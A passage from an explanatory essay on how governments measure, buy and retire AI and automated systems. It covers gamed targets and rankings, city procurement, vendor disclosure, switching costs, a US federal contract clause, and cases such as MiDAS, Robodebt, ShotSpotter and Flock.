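Orders from above avoid the problem of rivalry, but they leave local governments less free to reject or adapt policies that don't suit them. After 2013, officials' promotions depended less on inventing policies and more on carrying out Beijing's instructions, and local governments became twice as likely to copy those instructions word for word. Policies spread faster, but some provinces with little wind built wind farms. Luo and colleagues estimate that centrally imposed industrial policies suited local economies 18–22% less well, and that the economic costs of centralisation were more than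 four times its benefits.

### When the measure becomes the target

People being compared can make the comparison less accurate by changing what they do or report to look better. China's river monitoring is an unusually clear example. The government built a network of water monitoring stations in the 1990s, mainly for scientific purposes. From 2003, it set targets for the readings and considered them when promoting local officials.

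A station detects only pollution that enters the river upstream of it. He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, therefore compared polluting factories just upstream of the stations with those just downstream. Without the promotion incentive, officials would have had little reason to treat the two groups differently.

The upstream factories emitted over 57% less of the main pollutant the government was tracking. They were also over 24% less productive, largely because they had to invest in cleaning up. The productivity gap appeared only after 2003, only in polluting industries, and mainly in cities whose leaders had a realistic chance of promotion. It was larger around automated stations, whose readings are harder to falsify. This suggests that officials elsewhere sometimes falsified readings instead of reducing pollution.

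The targets still did some good. Average readings improved by more than half a grade on a six-point scale between 2002 and 2007, and national industrial emissions of the tracked pollutant fell, but people living just downstream of a station benefited much less. Chen, Kahn and colleagues also point out that officials had little incentive to reduce more harmful pollutants that weren't part of the target, such as lead and mercury. Holmström and Milgrom's theory of measured and unmeasured tasks would predict this.

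A minister who promises to halve the time it takes to process claims could meet the target by using AI to automate the simple ones and leaving the complicated ones in a queue that the published figure omits. Many claimants would be better off, but a disabled applicant with three part-time jobs and a missing document probably wouldn't be.

International rankings can create the same temptation. From 2003, the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports compared countries' business regulations, and the overall ranking eventually covered 190 economies. Governments took the ranking seriously. India, for example, made a good ranking an explicit goal and climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Many of the reforms that such governments adopted were probably useful, since slow approvals benefit few people.

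But the ranking was a poor guide to what firms experienced. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the time that procedures were supposed to take, according to *Doing Business*, with the time that firms reported in surveys, and found almost no relationship between the two. Much depended on how officials treated a particular firm, so a government could improve its official procedures and its rank without changing much for firms.

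In 2020, the World Bank found irregularities in its Doing Business data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. China ranked 78th in the 2018 report but should have ranked 85th. A law firm hired by the bank to investigate concluded that staff had altered China's data under pressure from senior leaders, although the bank's chief executive at the time disputed the firm's account of her role. The bank ended the reports in September 2021.

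### Rankings of AI and digital government

Several organisations now compare governments' use of technology in much the same way. The best-known AI comparison is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Its 2025 edition covers 195 governments and is meant to show how well each could use AI to benefit the public. It scores them on policy capacity, governance, infrastructure, public-sector adoption, the wider development and spread of AI, and resilience.

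Oxford Insights mostly measures what a government needs before it can use AI well, along with some signs that it has started. These are reasonable things to measure, because a country that lacks reliable electricity or people who understand the technology will struggle to build a good system. But a government could score well on them and still use its AI to refuse valid claims. Oxford Insights couldn't include wrongful refusals because countries don't publish comparable figures on them.

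The United Nations' E-Government Development Index has the same limitation. It averages scores for online services, telecommunications and human capital, which includes education. Assessors check whether government websites offer particular services and features. A country gets the same credit for letting people claim a benefit online whether the software that processes claims wrongly refuses 2% of claimants or 20%.

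The World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index likewise mainly measures which digital systems, services and institutions a government has. It sorts countries into broad groups, so governments should at least worry less about gaining or losing a few places. The European Commission's eGovernment Benchmark comes closer to measuring what citizens experience, because it uses mystery shoppers who try out online services for people in situations such as losing a job. They can tell whether a form is easy to find and understand, but they don't make real claims, so they can't find out whether an agency would refuse one.

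All four rankings therefore measure capacity, adoption or ease of use much more than benefit to citizens, as do the counts of AI systems and trained staff that Abu Dhabi publishes. This may not matter much when a government is only beginning to put services online, since almost any progress will save people time, but it matters more once software decides claims. A government that wants to climb these rankings has good reason to publish an AI strategy and move more services online. Rechecking a sample of refused claims would cost money, probably wouldn't improve its position, and might produce an embarrassing number that no other country had published.

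## How do governments choose AI systems, and what can they check?

Governments buy most of their AI from companies, so competition among vendors can favour citizen-aligned systems only if the officials buying them can recognise one. To find out how officials choose, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Five of the cities had no capacity to build AI themselves and bought it under the same rules as ordinary goods such as pencils and school buses.

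### From need to renewal

A purchase begins when a department decides it needs something, and vendors often influence that decision. Many officials learned what AI could do and what might go wrong from sales demonstrations. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give people false information.

For a large purchase, the city then publishes a request for proposals, which describes what it wants and invites bids. In one city, ten employees scored every bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three vendors for live demonstrations. Fixed criteria help prevent corruption, but a vendor with an experienced team and a sensible plan may still have software that misreads payslips.

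In many cities, the only other check is a review by IT staff, who look at security, ease of use and whether the product works with the city's other systems. Such a review suits ordinary software, which mostly does what its programmers intended. But staff can't tell from it whether a model makes accurate predictions about people, or whether a model that worked in another city will work in theirs.

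Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use the system. Staff could sometimes negotiate who would pay if somebody sued over bias, or add a right to audit the system's performance, but many vendors refused to change their terms. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and then found that its contract entitled it to only five support calls. After the software started causing harm, several employees regretted what they had agreed to. As Hart, Shleifer and Vishny assumed, no contract can cover everything that matters, and these cities had to sign theirs before they knew what could go wrong.

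When a contract comes up for renewal, the agency often doesn't know how well the system has worked, because vendors frequently provide no evaluations after launch. In one city that used AI to detect gunshots, the vendor supplied neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so staff created their own measures. Some employees welcomed doing evaluations themselves, since vendors have little reason to report bad results. Others thought vendors should do them, so some systems may never be evaluated.

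### Purchases that skip the tender

Most cities let employees make small purchases without a tender, because they treat price as a measure of risk. This works for office chairs, but a free transcription tool used by one city employee could have exposed residents' private information to its vendor. Gifts can also avoid a tender, as when the data-analysis company Palantir donated predictive policing software to New Orleans. Cities also "piggyback" on contracts that other governments have negotiated, usually without changing the terms. And vendors add AI features to products that a city already uses, and staff struggle to switch some of these features off.

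Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI without a formal tender. Interviews with 19 people can't establish a proportion, and the sample leaned towards large cities, but the conclusion is plausible because so many AI tools are now cheap or free. A complete system for deciding benefit claims would cost enough to require a tender. But an agency could receive a new AI feature through an update to its existing claims software, and better tender rules wouldn't cover that.

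Whether a review affects a purchase depends on who has the power to refuse it. In one city, official policy required an AI review, and an IT director refused to buy a product when its vendor called basic information about the model's performance "proprietary". Reviewers in other cities could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors hadn't met the city's standards. Those vendors learned that they could withhold their results and still win contracts.

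### What vendors put in writing

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, has tried to get more information from vendors with a standard form called the AI FactSheet. The form has 23 open questions on topics including a system's purpose, training data and performance. The coalition keeps a registry of completed forms so that governments can look up products before buying them.

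Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored the forms on several topics, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure).

Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, where 16 of the 39 got full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark and 10 the middle one. One vendor disclosed only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

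More than half of the forms (21 of 39 in the paper's detailed count, 22 in its overview) contained no performance results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. The vendors who did give numbers often didn't describe the test, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of them had used a public dataset, so an official couldn't fairly compare one vendor's 90% with another's 85%. Some vendors answered the question about performance with savings in staff time, such as a 70–90% cut in report-writing time.

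The forms rarely included tests that would have revealed a system's limitations or the harm it might do. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, but a buyer can't learn from that how biased the system is or how often the reviewers notice it.

Economic theory suggests that this silence shouldn't last. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that the seller with the best product will publish its results. The second-best seller then has to publish too, because buyers will assume the worst about anyone who doesn't, and the same reasoning applies to each seller below. But this works only if buyers understand the results and penalise sellers who withhold them. One privacy specialist told Johnson's team that her department asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy without knowing what a good answer would be. A city finance specialist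 who spoke to Kuehnert's team wanted to know only how the product solved the problem, not the technical detail. The coalition itself mainly checks that forms are complete.

Vendors had their own reasons for withholding information. Many saw the form as an advertisement, since it might be the first thing a customer read about them. They also worried that competitors could use public-records laws to obtain anything they told a government, and one described its methods as "our edge". Others had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data had gone into it.

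These are good reasons to withhold methods or training data, but weaker reasons to withhold error rates. A competitor can't copy a product from its error rate, and a vendor can test its own product without knowing how another company trained the model it uses. It seems more likely that vendors whose results weren't good saw nothing to gain from publishing them, and that some vendors had never run the tests.

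Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation. A vague answer about human review, for instance, gives an official a reason to ask who the reviewers are and what they do. One agency employee said a vendor had tried to answer the form honestly because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew that nobody was trying to catch it out. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone, and to consider helping governments share their experiences of vendors. They also recommend audits and trials. Their approach may well produce more honest answers, but it could also protect the incumbent, because a vendor that has spent three years earning an agency's trust has an advantage over a newcomer with more accurate software.

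### What an agency could measure for itself

An agency doesn't need to know a vendor's secrets to measure how often its software is wrong. Suppose experienced caseworkers recheck a random sample of 400 refused claims and find that 24 of them, or 6%, were valid. The margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of errors and n is the size of the sample. With p = 0.06 and n = 400, this comes to 2.3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 3.7% and 8.3%. That is precise enough to distinguish this system from one that wrongly refuses 2%. At two hours a claim, the recheck would take one caseworker about half a year.

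Bias is harder to measure. If only 40 of the 400 claims came from people who speak a particular language at home, the margin of error for that group would be about seven percentage points either way, which is larger than the error rate. The agency would have to sample many more of that group's claims.

Even an agency that finds a problem may be unable to fix it. A publicly funded college in Ontario bought a platform that predicts which new students are likely to drop out, so that advisers can contact them. Staff could see little of how the platform processed the data and couldn't change the models it chose, so they could only adjust the scores it produced. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six ways of making such scores fairer. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's system, so they built a similar model from 168,550 of the college's student records and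 treated it as if they had no access to its workings.

The adjustments moved mistakes from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the gaps. Two of them favoured groups already doing well, because they identified disadvantaged groups by their size. McConvey and colleagues call the result "fairness theatre", in which the figures on an administrator's screen improve while some students still miss out on help.

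The contract is only partly to blame. When groups of students finish their courses at different rates, no model can meet every common definition of fairness at once, whoever controls it. The real system may also make different mistakes from the replica. But a college that controlled its model could at least change what the model predicts, which matters because a student's chance of leaving is a poor guide to whether advice would help.

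### Few suppliers and high switching costs

A government that is unhappy with its vendor can switch only if another vendor is available. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved with AI in British public services, particularly in local councils and special education. One interviewee described the council market as having "a very small number of specialist providers" that want to add their own AI to their products and charge for it. Another said councils were "at the mercy of vendors" when they needed changes.

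Lyu and colleagues also cite more than £1 billion in contracts for Microsoft since 2018, nearly three times the total for Palantir, the next-largest supplier. Much of the Microsoft total was probably spent on ordinary software, so the interviews are better evidence about the market for AI that assesses people.

The study found that the councils bought AI more because they feared falling behind than because of evidence about costs and benefits, and that they rarely discussed error rates or appeals. Some had built their own tools or worked with universities, but few have the staff for this, since only about 2% of local public-sector employees have a background in digital technology or data.

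Switching costs can protect a vendor even when it has several competitors. An agency that replaces its claims software has to transfer records, retrain staff and risk payments stopping. A rival's product therefore has to be better by enough to justify the switch.

Vendors may offer very low introductory prices because of the same costs. Suppose two vendors can each serve an agency for $1 million a year, and that switching vendors after the first year would cost the agency $600,000. In the second year, the vendor with the contract can charge almost $1.6 million before the agency would save money by leaving. Both vendors know this beforehand, so they will bid as little as $400,000 for the first year. The agency ends up paying $2 million over the two years, just as it would if switching were free.

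A low introductory price doesn't necessarily cost taxpayers more overall, but it makes competition less effective at selecting better systems. In the second year, a rival whose system is worth $500,000 more to the agency still can't win, because the incumbent can cut its price to $1 million and keep the contract. Vendors compete hardest in the first year, when the agency knows least about how their systems will treat people. A small company that can't afford to lose $600,000 at the start may not compete at all.

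AI vendors have offered the US government some extremely low introductory prices through its OneGov programme. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, uses the programme to negotiate discounts for the whole government. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply their chatbots to agencies for $1 for a year. Google then offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency through 2026, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents until March 2027.

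These deals let agencies try several products for almost nothing, which could help them choose well later. Whether it does depends largely on how deeply they build a product into their work in the meantime. Staff can move from one general-purpose chatbot to another fairly easily, and several departments did so in early 2026 during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An agency would find it much harder to replace a model that it had connected to its case records and used to draft thousands of decisions.

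The programme has also begun to include smaller firms. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reports that a Maryland company will offer discounts on licences and pilot projects until September 2028. But a small firm has much less money than Google to spend on winning customers.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, could make switching providers cheaper. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter supporting them in July 2026, arguing that they help customers avoid depending on a single provider, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since it would sell more chips if more organisations ran their own models. The argument is still sound within limits, because an agency with an open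 model can hire a different company to run it, although it would have to move its records and retrain its staff.

### The federal contract clause

GSA has also tried to let federal buyers demand more from vendors. It published a draft contract clause in March 2026 and a revised one in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The final version became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. It applies when the government buys chatbots, agents or other products in which a large language model is an important feature and handles government data.

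Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). They must tell the government within seven days about any significant change that makes a model more biased, less safe or less accurate. The government may run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend a model at any time. If it ends a contract because of the vendor's failings, the vendor may have to pay towards the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

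Two other provisions of the clause address problems that the American cities ran into. One makes the clause override any conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The other, as Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs. An agency could therefore give the old and new models the same cases and see which decisions changed.

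GSA dropped most of a requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles". In the March draft, these included being a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that didn't favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. Vendors must still supply documents about the principles on request, and the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final clause a better balance but warns that an official could still use it to put political pressure on a vendor. Such pressure would make a model more buyer-aligned without necessarily helping citizens.

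The final clause also covers fewer kinds of AI than the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which applied to all of them. The final clause wouldn't cover an older statistical model that scores benefit claims for fraud, however many people the model affected.

The clause is mainly about protecting the government's data and doesn't require vendors to provide evidence that their systems benefit the public. It allows agencies to test for accuracy and bias but doesn't require them to. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, but gives no advantage to the vendor with the best results. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thinks parts of the clause could discourage technology companies from selling to the government, which would leave agencies with fewer products to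 compare.

### Why the best hurricane model won

The US National Hurricane Center chooses its AI under very different conditions. While a storm is active, the centre forecasts its position and strength every six hours, up to five days ahead, and collects forecasts from several rival computer models. Satellites and aircraft then show where the storm went, so anyone can measure how far off each forecast was.

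Forecasters often express the results as skill:

Skill = 100 × (baseline error − model error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple forecast based on the storm's current movement and what past storms did. If the baseline misses by 200 miles and a model misses by 80, the model's skill is 60%. Comparing the model with the baseline allows for some storms being easier to predict than others.

The centre began using AI models in June 2025, including one from Google DeepMind. In a preliminary analysis of that year's Atlantic season, the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy found that DeepMind's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with about 360 for the US government's main global weather model.

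Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that in 2026, up to 6 September, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the centre's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and predicted storm strength about as well. These results cover only part of a season, but they agree with the longer record. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and that the centre ranks it among its best tools.

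The forecasting centre chose on merit here because better forecasts were so easy to recognise. A ten-day storm produces about 40 sets of forecasts, and within days forecasters can check them against the storm's path, which nobody seriously disputes. Several models forecast the same storm, so the centre can rely more on a new one without cancelling a contract for the old one. Forecasters and the public also both want accurate forecasts.

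| | Hurricane paths | Benefit claims | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Hundreds of forecasts a season | Often thousands a month | Often thousands a month |
| When the right answer emerges | Within days | Months later, if someone appeals or rechecks the claim | Perhaps never, if nobody reports the crime |
| Agreement on the right answer | Almost complete | Caseworkers and courts may differ | People disagree about what counts as success |
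| Effect of the decision on the evidence | None, because a forecast doesn't move a storm | A refused claimant may give up and leave no sign of the error | Police record more offences where they patrol |
| Rival systems on the same cases | Several | Usually none | Usually none |

Benefits offices and police forces make plenty of decisions they could learn from, but they have no quick and reliable way to tell which ones were right. The problem is worse in policing. If software sends officers to a neighbourhood and they make arrests there, the arrests seem to confirm the prediction, even if officers would have found just as many offences somewhere else. Rechecking a sample of police records wouldn't correct this, because the records omit offences that went undetected elsewhere.

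An agency could test two rival vendors' systems on the same thousand old claims, which experienced caseworkers had already decided with care, and compare the mistakes. But it would need access to both systems before choosing one, and the cities that Johnson's team studied generally had to sign a contract before getting access.

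## Are AI systems that harm citizens found and removed?

An agency that can't tell whether a system is good before buying it may still find out afterwards. Competition could then work slowly, as agencies notice which systems do harm and replace them. But this only works if somebody discovers the harm and the discovery leads to the system's removal. Six well-known cases show who discovered the harm and how long the systems stayed in use afterwards.

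### Accusing people who claim benefits

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, software that searched claimants' records for discrepancies and automatically determined whether they were fraud. By August 2015 it had flagged more than 50,000 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). When the state first checked findings that no employee had reviewed, 93% were wrong. The agency had also imposed large fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

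The United Auto Workers union, a legal non-profit and several of the accused sued. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped the automatic accusations in 2015, and in a 2017 settlement it agreed to notify people properly and give them time to respond. In January 2024, more than eight years after a separate class action began, a court approved $20 million in compensation for about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

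Michigan stopped the automatic fraud accusations but kept the software, MiDAS. In March 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) was still installing a replacement for its ten-year-old computer system. The main vendor, Fast Enterprises, faced few consequences. MiDAS cost the state $47 million, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, while Fast and another contractor settled with four claimants for $180,000. Fast went on to supply unemployment systems to other states, including Washington and Massachusetts. These later sales don't necessarily show that selection failed, because Michigan had chosen to do without human checks and another state could use similar software more carefully.

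Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight they were out of work. The government asked people in this position to prove otherwise or repay the benefits.

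By early 2017, newspapers were reporting that Robodebt had raised false debts. That year, a tribunal member ruled that averaging income couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and other claimants couldn't easily use such rulings because the tribunal didn't publish them. The governing coalition won re-election in May 2019. Robodebt ended that November, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

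Australia's robodebt scheme falsely accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money. In 2020, the government agreed to repay A$751 million, plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. A royal commission published damning findings in 2023, which prompted lawyers to reopen the settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* confirms that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports 125,000 registered claimants, which works out to about A$3,800 each.

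In the Netherlands, the tax authority began using a self-learning model in 2013 to decide which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, could then have to repay a whole year's benefits. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims of the wider scandal, though the model didn't select all of them and some of the harsh treatment started before the model was introduced.

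A lawyer for some of the parents, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years uncovering what had happened. The tax authority stopped using the model in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. Two months later, the prime minister's party won the election with one more seat than before, and he returned to office.

### A chatbot that gave illegal advice

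New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer questions from business owners. Soon afterwards, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it with questions whose answers they could look up. According to VICE, the chatbot told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal rent vouchers. Both practices are illegal in New York.

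These errors were much easier to find than a wrongful refusal because the reporters didn't need access to the vendor's code or the city's records. The city also had good reason to protect its reputation. The commissioner responsible for the chatbot had told a panel that government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time". Yet The Markup (2024) reported that the bot was still running in April 2024, after the reporters had published their findings. It stayed online for nearly two more years.

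New York City dropped the chatbot only after a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026. Within weeks, he said he would end it. The previous mayor, Eric Adams, had dropped out of the election, so voters never got to judge him on the chatbot. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that Mamdani used it as a symbol of waste when explaining a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at about $500,000, or 0.004% of the gap.

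Nobody knows how many people followed the chatbot's advice. Its failure did little harm to Microsoft, whose cloud platform it ran on, because the contract was a tiny part of the company's business. The city's wider MyCity project, meant to bring many services together online, had cost $100 million by the time the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* called it poorly managed.

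### Listening for gunshots

ShotSpotter, sold by the American company SoundThinking, uses microphones on rooftops and lamp posts to detect loud bangs. Software and human reviewers decide which sound like gunfire, then alert the police. This can bring officers to a victim nobody has reported, but it can also send them, expecting an armed suspect, to a street where a car has backfired.

New York's comptroller, Brad Lander, found in a 2024 audit that police confirmed a shooting after about 13% of alerts from ShotSpotter, SoundThinking's gunshot detection system. He later refused to register a renewal of the contract, arguing in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* that the contract gave the company no incentive to reduce false alarms. But some unconfirmed alerts may have been for real shootings. In June 2023, officers confirmed shootings after 122 of 940 alerts,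 ruled them out after 47 and couldn't tell whether the other 771 were for shootings. SoundThinking replied that the police department had repeatedly affirmed the system's value. If so, the system satisfied its buyer, whether or not it benefited residents.

Cities with much the same evidence have reached different decisions. Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, ended ShotSpotter in September 2024, as he had promised during his campaign. Aldermen had voted overwhelmingly for an ordinance that would have let them keep it, but he vetoed it, according to Police Magazine's *Mayor Ends Chicago's Use of ShotSpotter* (2024). In February 2026, officials in Savannah, Georgia, proposed a three-year renewal at $274,458 a year. The City of Savannah's *Authorize the City Manager to Execute a Contract* (2026) recommends the renewal because it would fix the price and make budgeting easier.

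Elsewhere, cities have begun to consider rival vendors. *Detroit may replace its controversial ShotSpotter technology* (2026) reports that the city's police chief told councillors in May 2026 that ShotSpotter had been the only gunshot detection technology available when Detroit first bought it, but that there were now other options. He asked for nine more months, at a cost of $2.06 million, to compare bids. The council narrowly agreed to an extension in June (Dailey, 2026, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to extend gunshot detection tech*). Denver, which has used ShotSpotter for a decade, is also seeking bids before its $4.7 million contract expires on 31 December. Both cities could end up with a more accurate system, or with one that is cheaper but sends officers to just as many false alarms, such as backfiring cars.

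### Cameras that record every car

Flock Safety is the best test of the six because thousands of agencies use much the same product and each can stop using it independently. Its cameras photograph passing cars and record their number plates, which police use to look for stolen vehicles or trace suspects' movements. Bot Mutiny's *Flock Safety to Cut About 18% of Staff After Buyout Program* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the network includes about 120,000 cameras and more than 4,800 police agencies.

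Police in one city can often search another city's camera records. Mountain View, California, designed its pilot programme to block searches by immigration officers and out-of-state agencies, but an audit showed that the system didn't enforce these limits, according to Mayors Innovation Project's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026). Unauthorised agencies had been searching the data for more than a year. The city turned off all 30 of its cameras, and the council voted unanimously in February 2026 to end the contract.

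Santa Cruz had a similar experience with its eight cameras. Fortune (2026) reports that Flock responded by switching off its national search tool for agencies in California and blocking searches that mentioned immigration. Competition is supposed to produce such improvements, but these came too late for Flock to keep Santa Cruz as a customer.

Other cities were slower to act or chose a different remedy. San José kept its cameras in March 2026 but tightened its rules. In *PAB Review and Recommendation*, San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board (2025) said that Flock and the police were breaking a local surveillance law, and urged the council to stop using the cameras until the police had revised their report. A month later, in December 2025, the council voted to keep them, although most of the hundreds of residents who spoke were opposed, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of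 license plate reader technology* (2025). The council voted unanimously to shut them off almost a year later, according to the campaign site DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026).

Los Angeles announced in July 2026 that it wouldn't renew its contract with Flock Safety, mainly because the terms let Flock own the data. An inspector general had also found that police investigated 161 car owners in two months after the cameras wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. But within a week of the announcement, the police were renegotiating. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) reported in September that they still hadn't reached a deal.

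Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had cancelled or suspended Flock contracts since 2021 in its *Flock Termination Tracker*. Ninety of them did so in August 2026, four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot. Even if all 214 had been police agencies that left for good, Flock would have lost less than 5% of its police customers by the end of August.

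Opposition came from both parties and from ordinary voters. In late August, the Republican governor of Texas barred state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, just before the Texas Tribune revealed that one agency had quietly spent $30 million from a car insurance tax on them. Florida banned plate readers from state highways. On 3 November, voters in League City, Texas, rejected their city's 55 cameras by 25,436 to 21,673 (Percival, 2026, *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*). The vote was advisory, but the council had promised to follow it.

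Hughes (2026) found in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* that some surveillance cameras stayed in service after cities cancelled their contracts, and that police departments resorted to unplugging or removing them.

Investors valued Flock at $8.4 billion in April 2026, according to *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026). In December, after a round of departures in the autumn, the company cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs. *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce* (ABC News, 2026) attributes the cuts to slower growth than the company expected, and notes that Flock didn't blame the misuse of its cameras. Flock did, however, promise a new product to prevent such misuse. Mountain View's experience suggests that Flock's remaining customers should test whether the product works.

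### What ended each system

| System | What it did | People harmed | How long it ran | Who exposed it | What ended it | What became of the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Accused unemployed people of fraud | As many as 40,000 | 2013–2015, for automatic accusations | Claimants, their lawyers and a union | Lawsuits | Won work in other states |
| Robodebt | Averaged income to calculate debts | Hundreds of thousands | 2015–2019 | Claimants, lawyers and journalists | A court case, which the government conceded | None, because the government ran it |
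| Dutch childcare benefits | Chose claims for checks | Over 40,000 parents, not all because of the model | 2013–2020 | A lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists and MPs | Political pressure | None, because the tax authority ran it |
| MyCity chatbot | Gave some businesses illegal advice | Unknown | 2023–2026 | Journalists | A new mayor | Little effect on Microsoft |
| ShotSpotter | Alerted police to possible gunshots | Unknown | 2018–2024 in Chicago, still in use elsewhere | Auditors and campaigners | A new mayor in Chicago | Lost Chicago, and faces rivals in Detroit and Denver |
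| Flock | Recorded passing cars | Unknown | Since 2017, still in use in most places | Auditors, journalists and campaigners | Councils, governors and a local vote | Losing customers and cutting staff |

There is no sign that any of these systems ended because residents moved away, not even Flock, though many of the drivers it recorded could afford to move. Rival vendors haven't yet removed any either, but they may in Detroit and Denver. Other companies also sell plate readers to police forces that are unhappy with Flock. A city that switches gets new terms for its data but still records everyone who drives past.

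Comparison between places probably did more. The City of Minneapolis' *Landscape of Municipal Analysis on Gunshot Detection Systems* gathers evaluations from Chicago, New York and several other places, and officials ought to learn from each other this way. Flock cancellations rose fourfold in a month, which suggests that councils were watching one another, though they may all have been reacting to the same news. Either way, once one city had found a problem, others could check their own search records for it.

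Courts did the most to stop the harmful systems in Michigan and Australia, while journalists and auditors supplied much of the evidence elsewhere. Elections had mixed effects. New mayors ended two of the systems, and League City's voters decided directly whether to keep theirs. But Australians re-elected the government that was running Robodebt, and the Dutch prime minister's party gained a seat after the childcare scandal. Most voters had never received a false debt notice, and in a general election they have to weigh everything a government does.

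This may explain why Flock's customers turned against it so quickly. Its cameras record the cars of rich and poor residents alike, so the residents best able to complain had their own reasons to do so. Removing a camera is also much easier than replacing an agency's claims software, because a city can cover a camera with a plastic bag without interrupting anyone's benefits.

Public pressure can remove a useful system if its harms are easier to see than its benefits, so fast removal doesn't prove that a system did more harm than good. Residents can see a camera at the end of their street and read about police officers who abuse it, but they rarely hear about a burglary it helped solve. Percival points out that League City's voters decided whether to keep the cameras, which is a different question from whether the cameras help solve crimes.

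### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam found the faults in a welfare system before relying on it. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes the case. The city wanted a model to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look, and it knew from the childcare scandal that such a system could do serious harm. Its model, Smart Check, was trained on about 3,400 earlier investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, which did not include nationality or gender.

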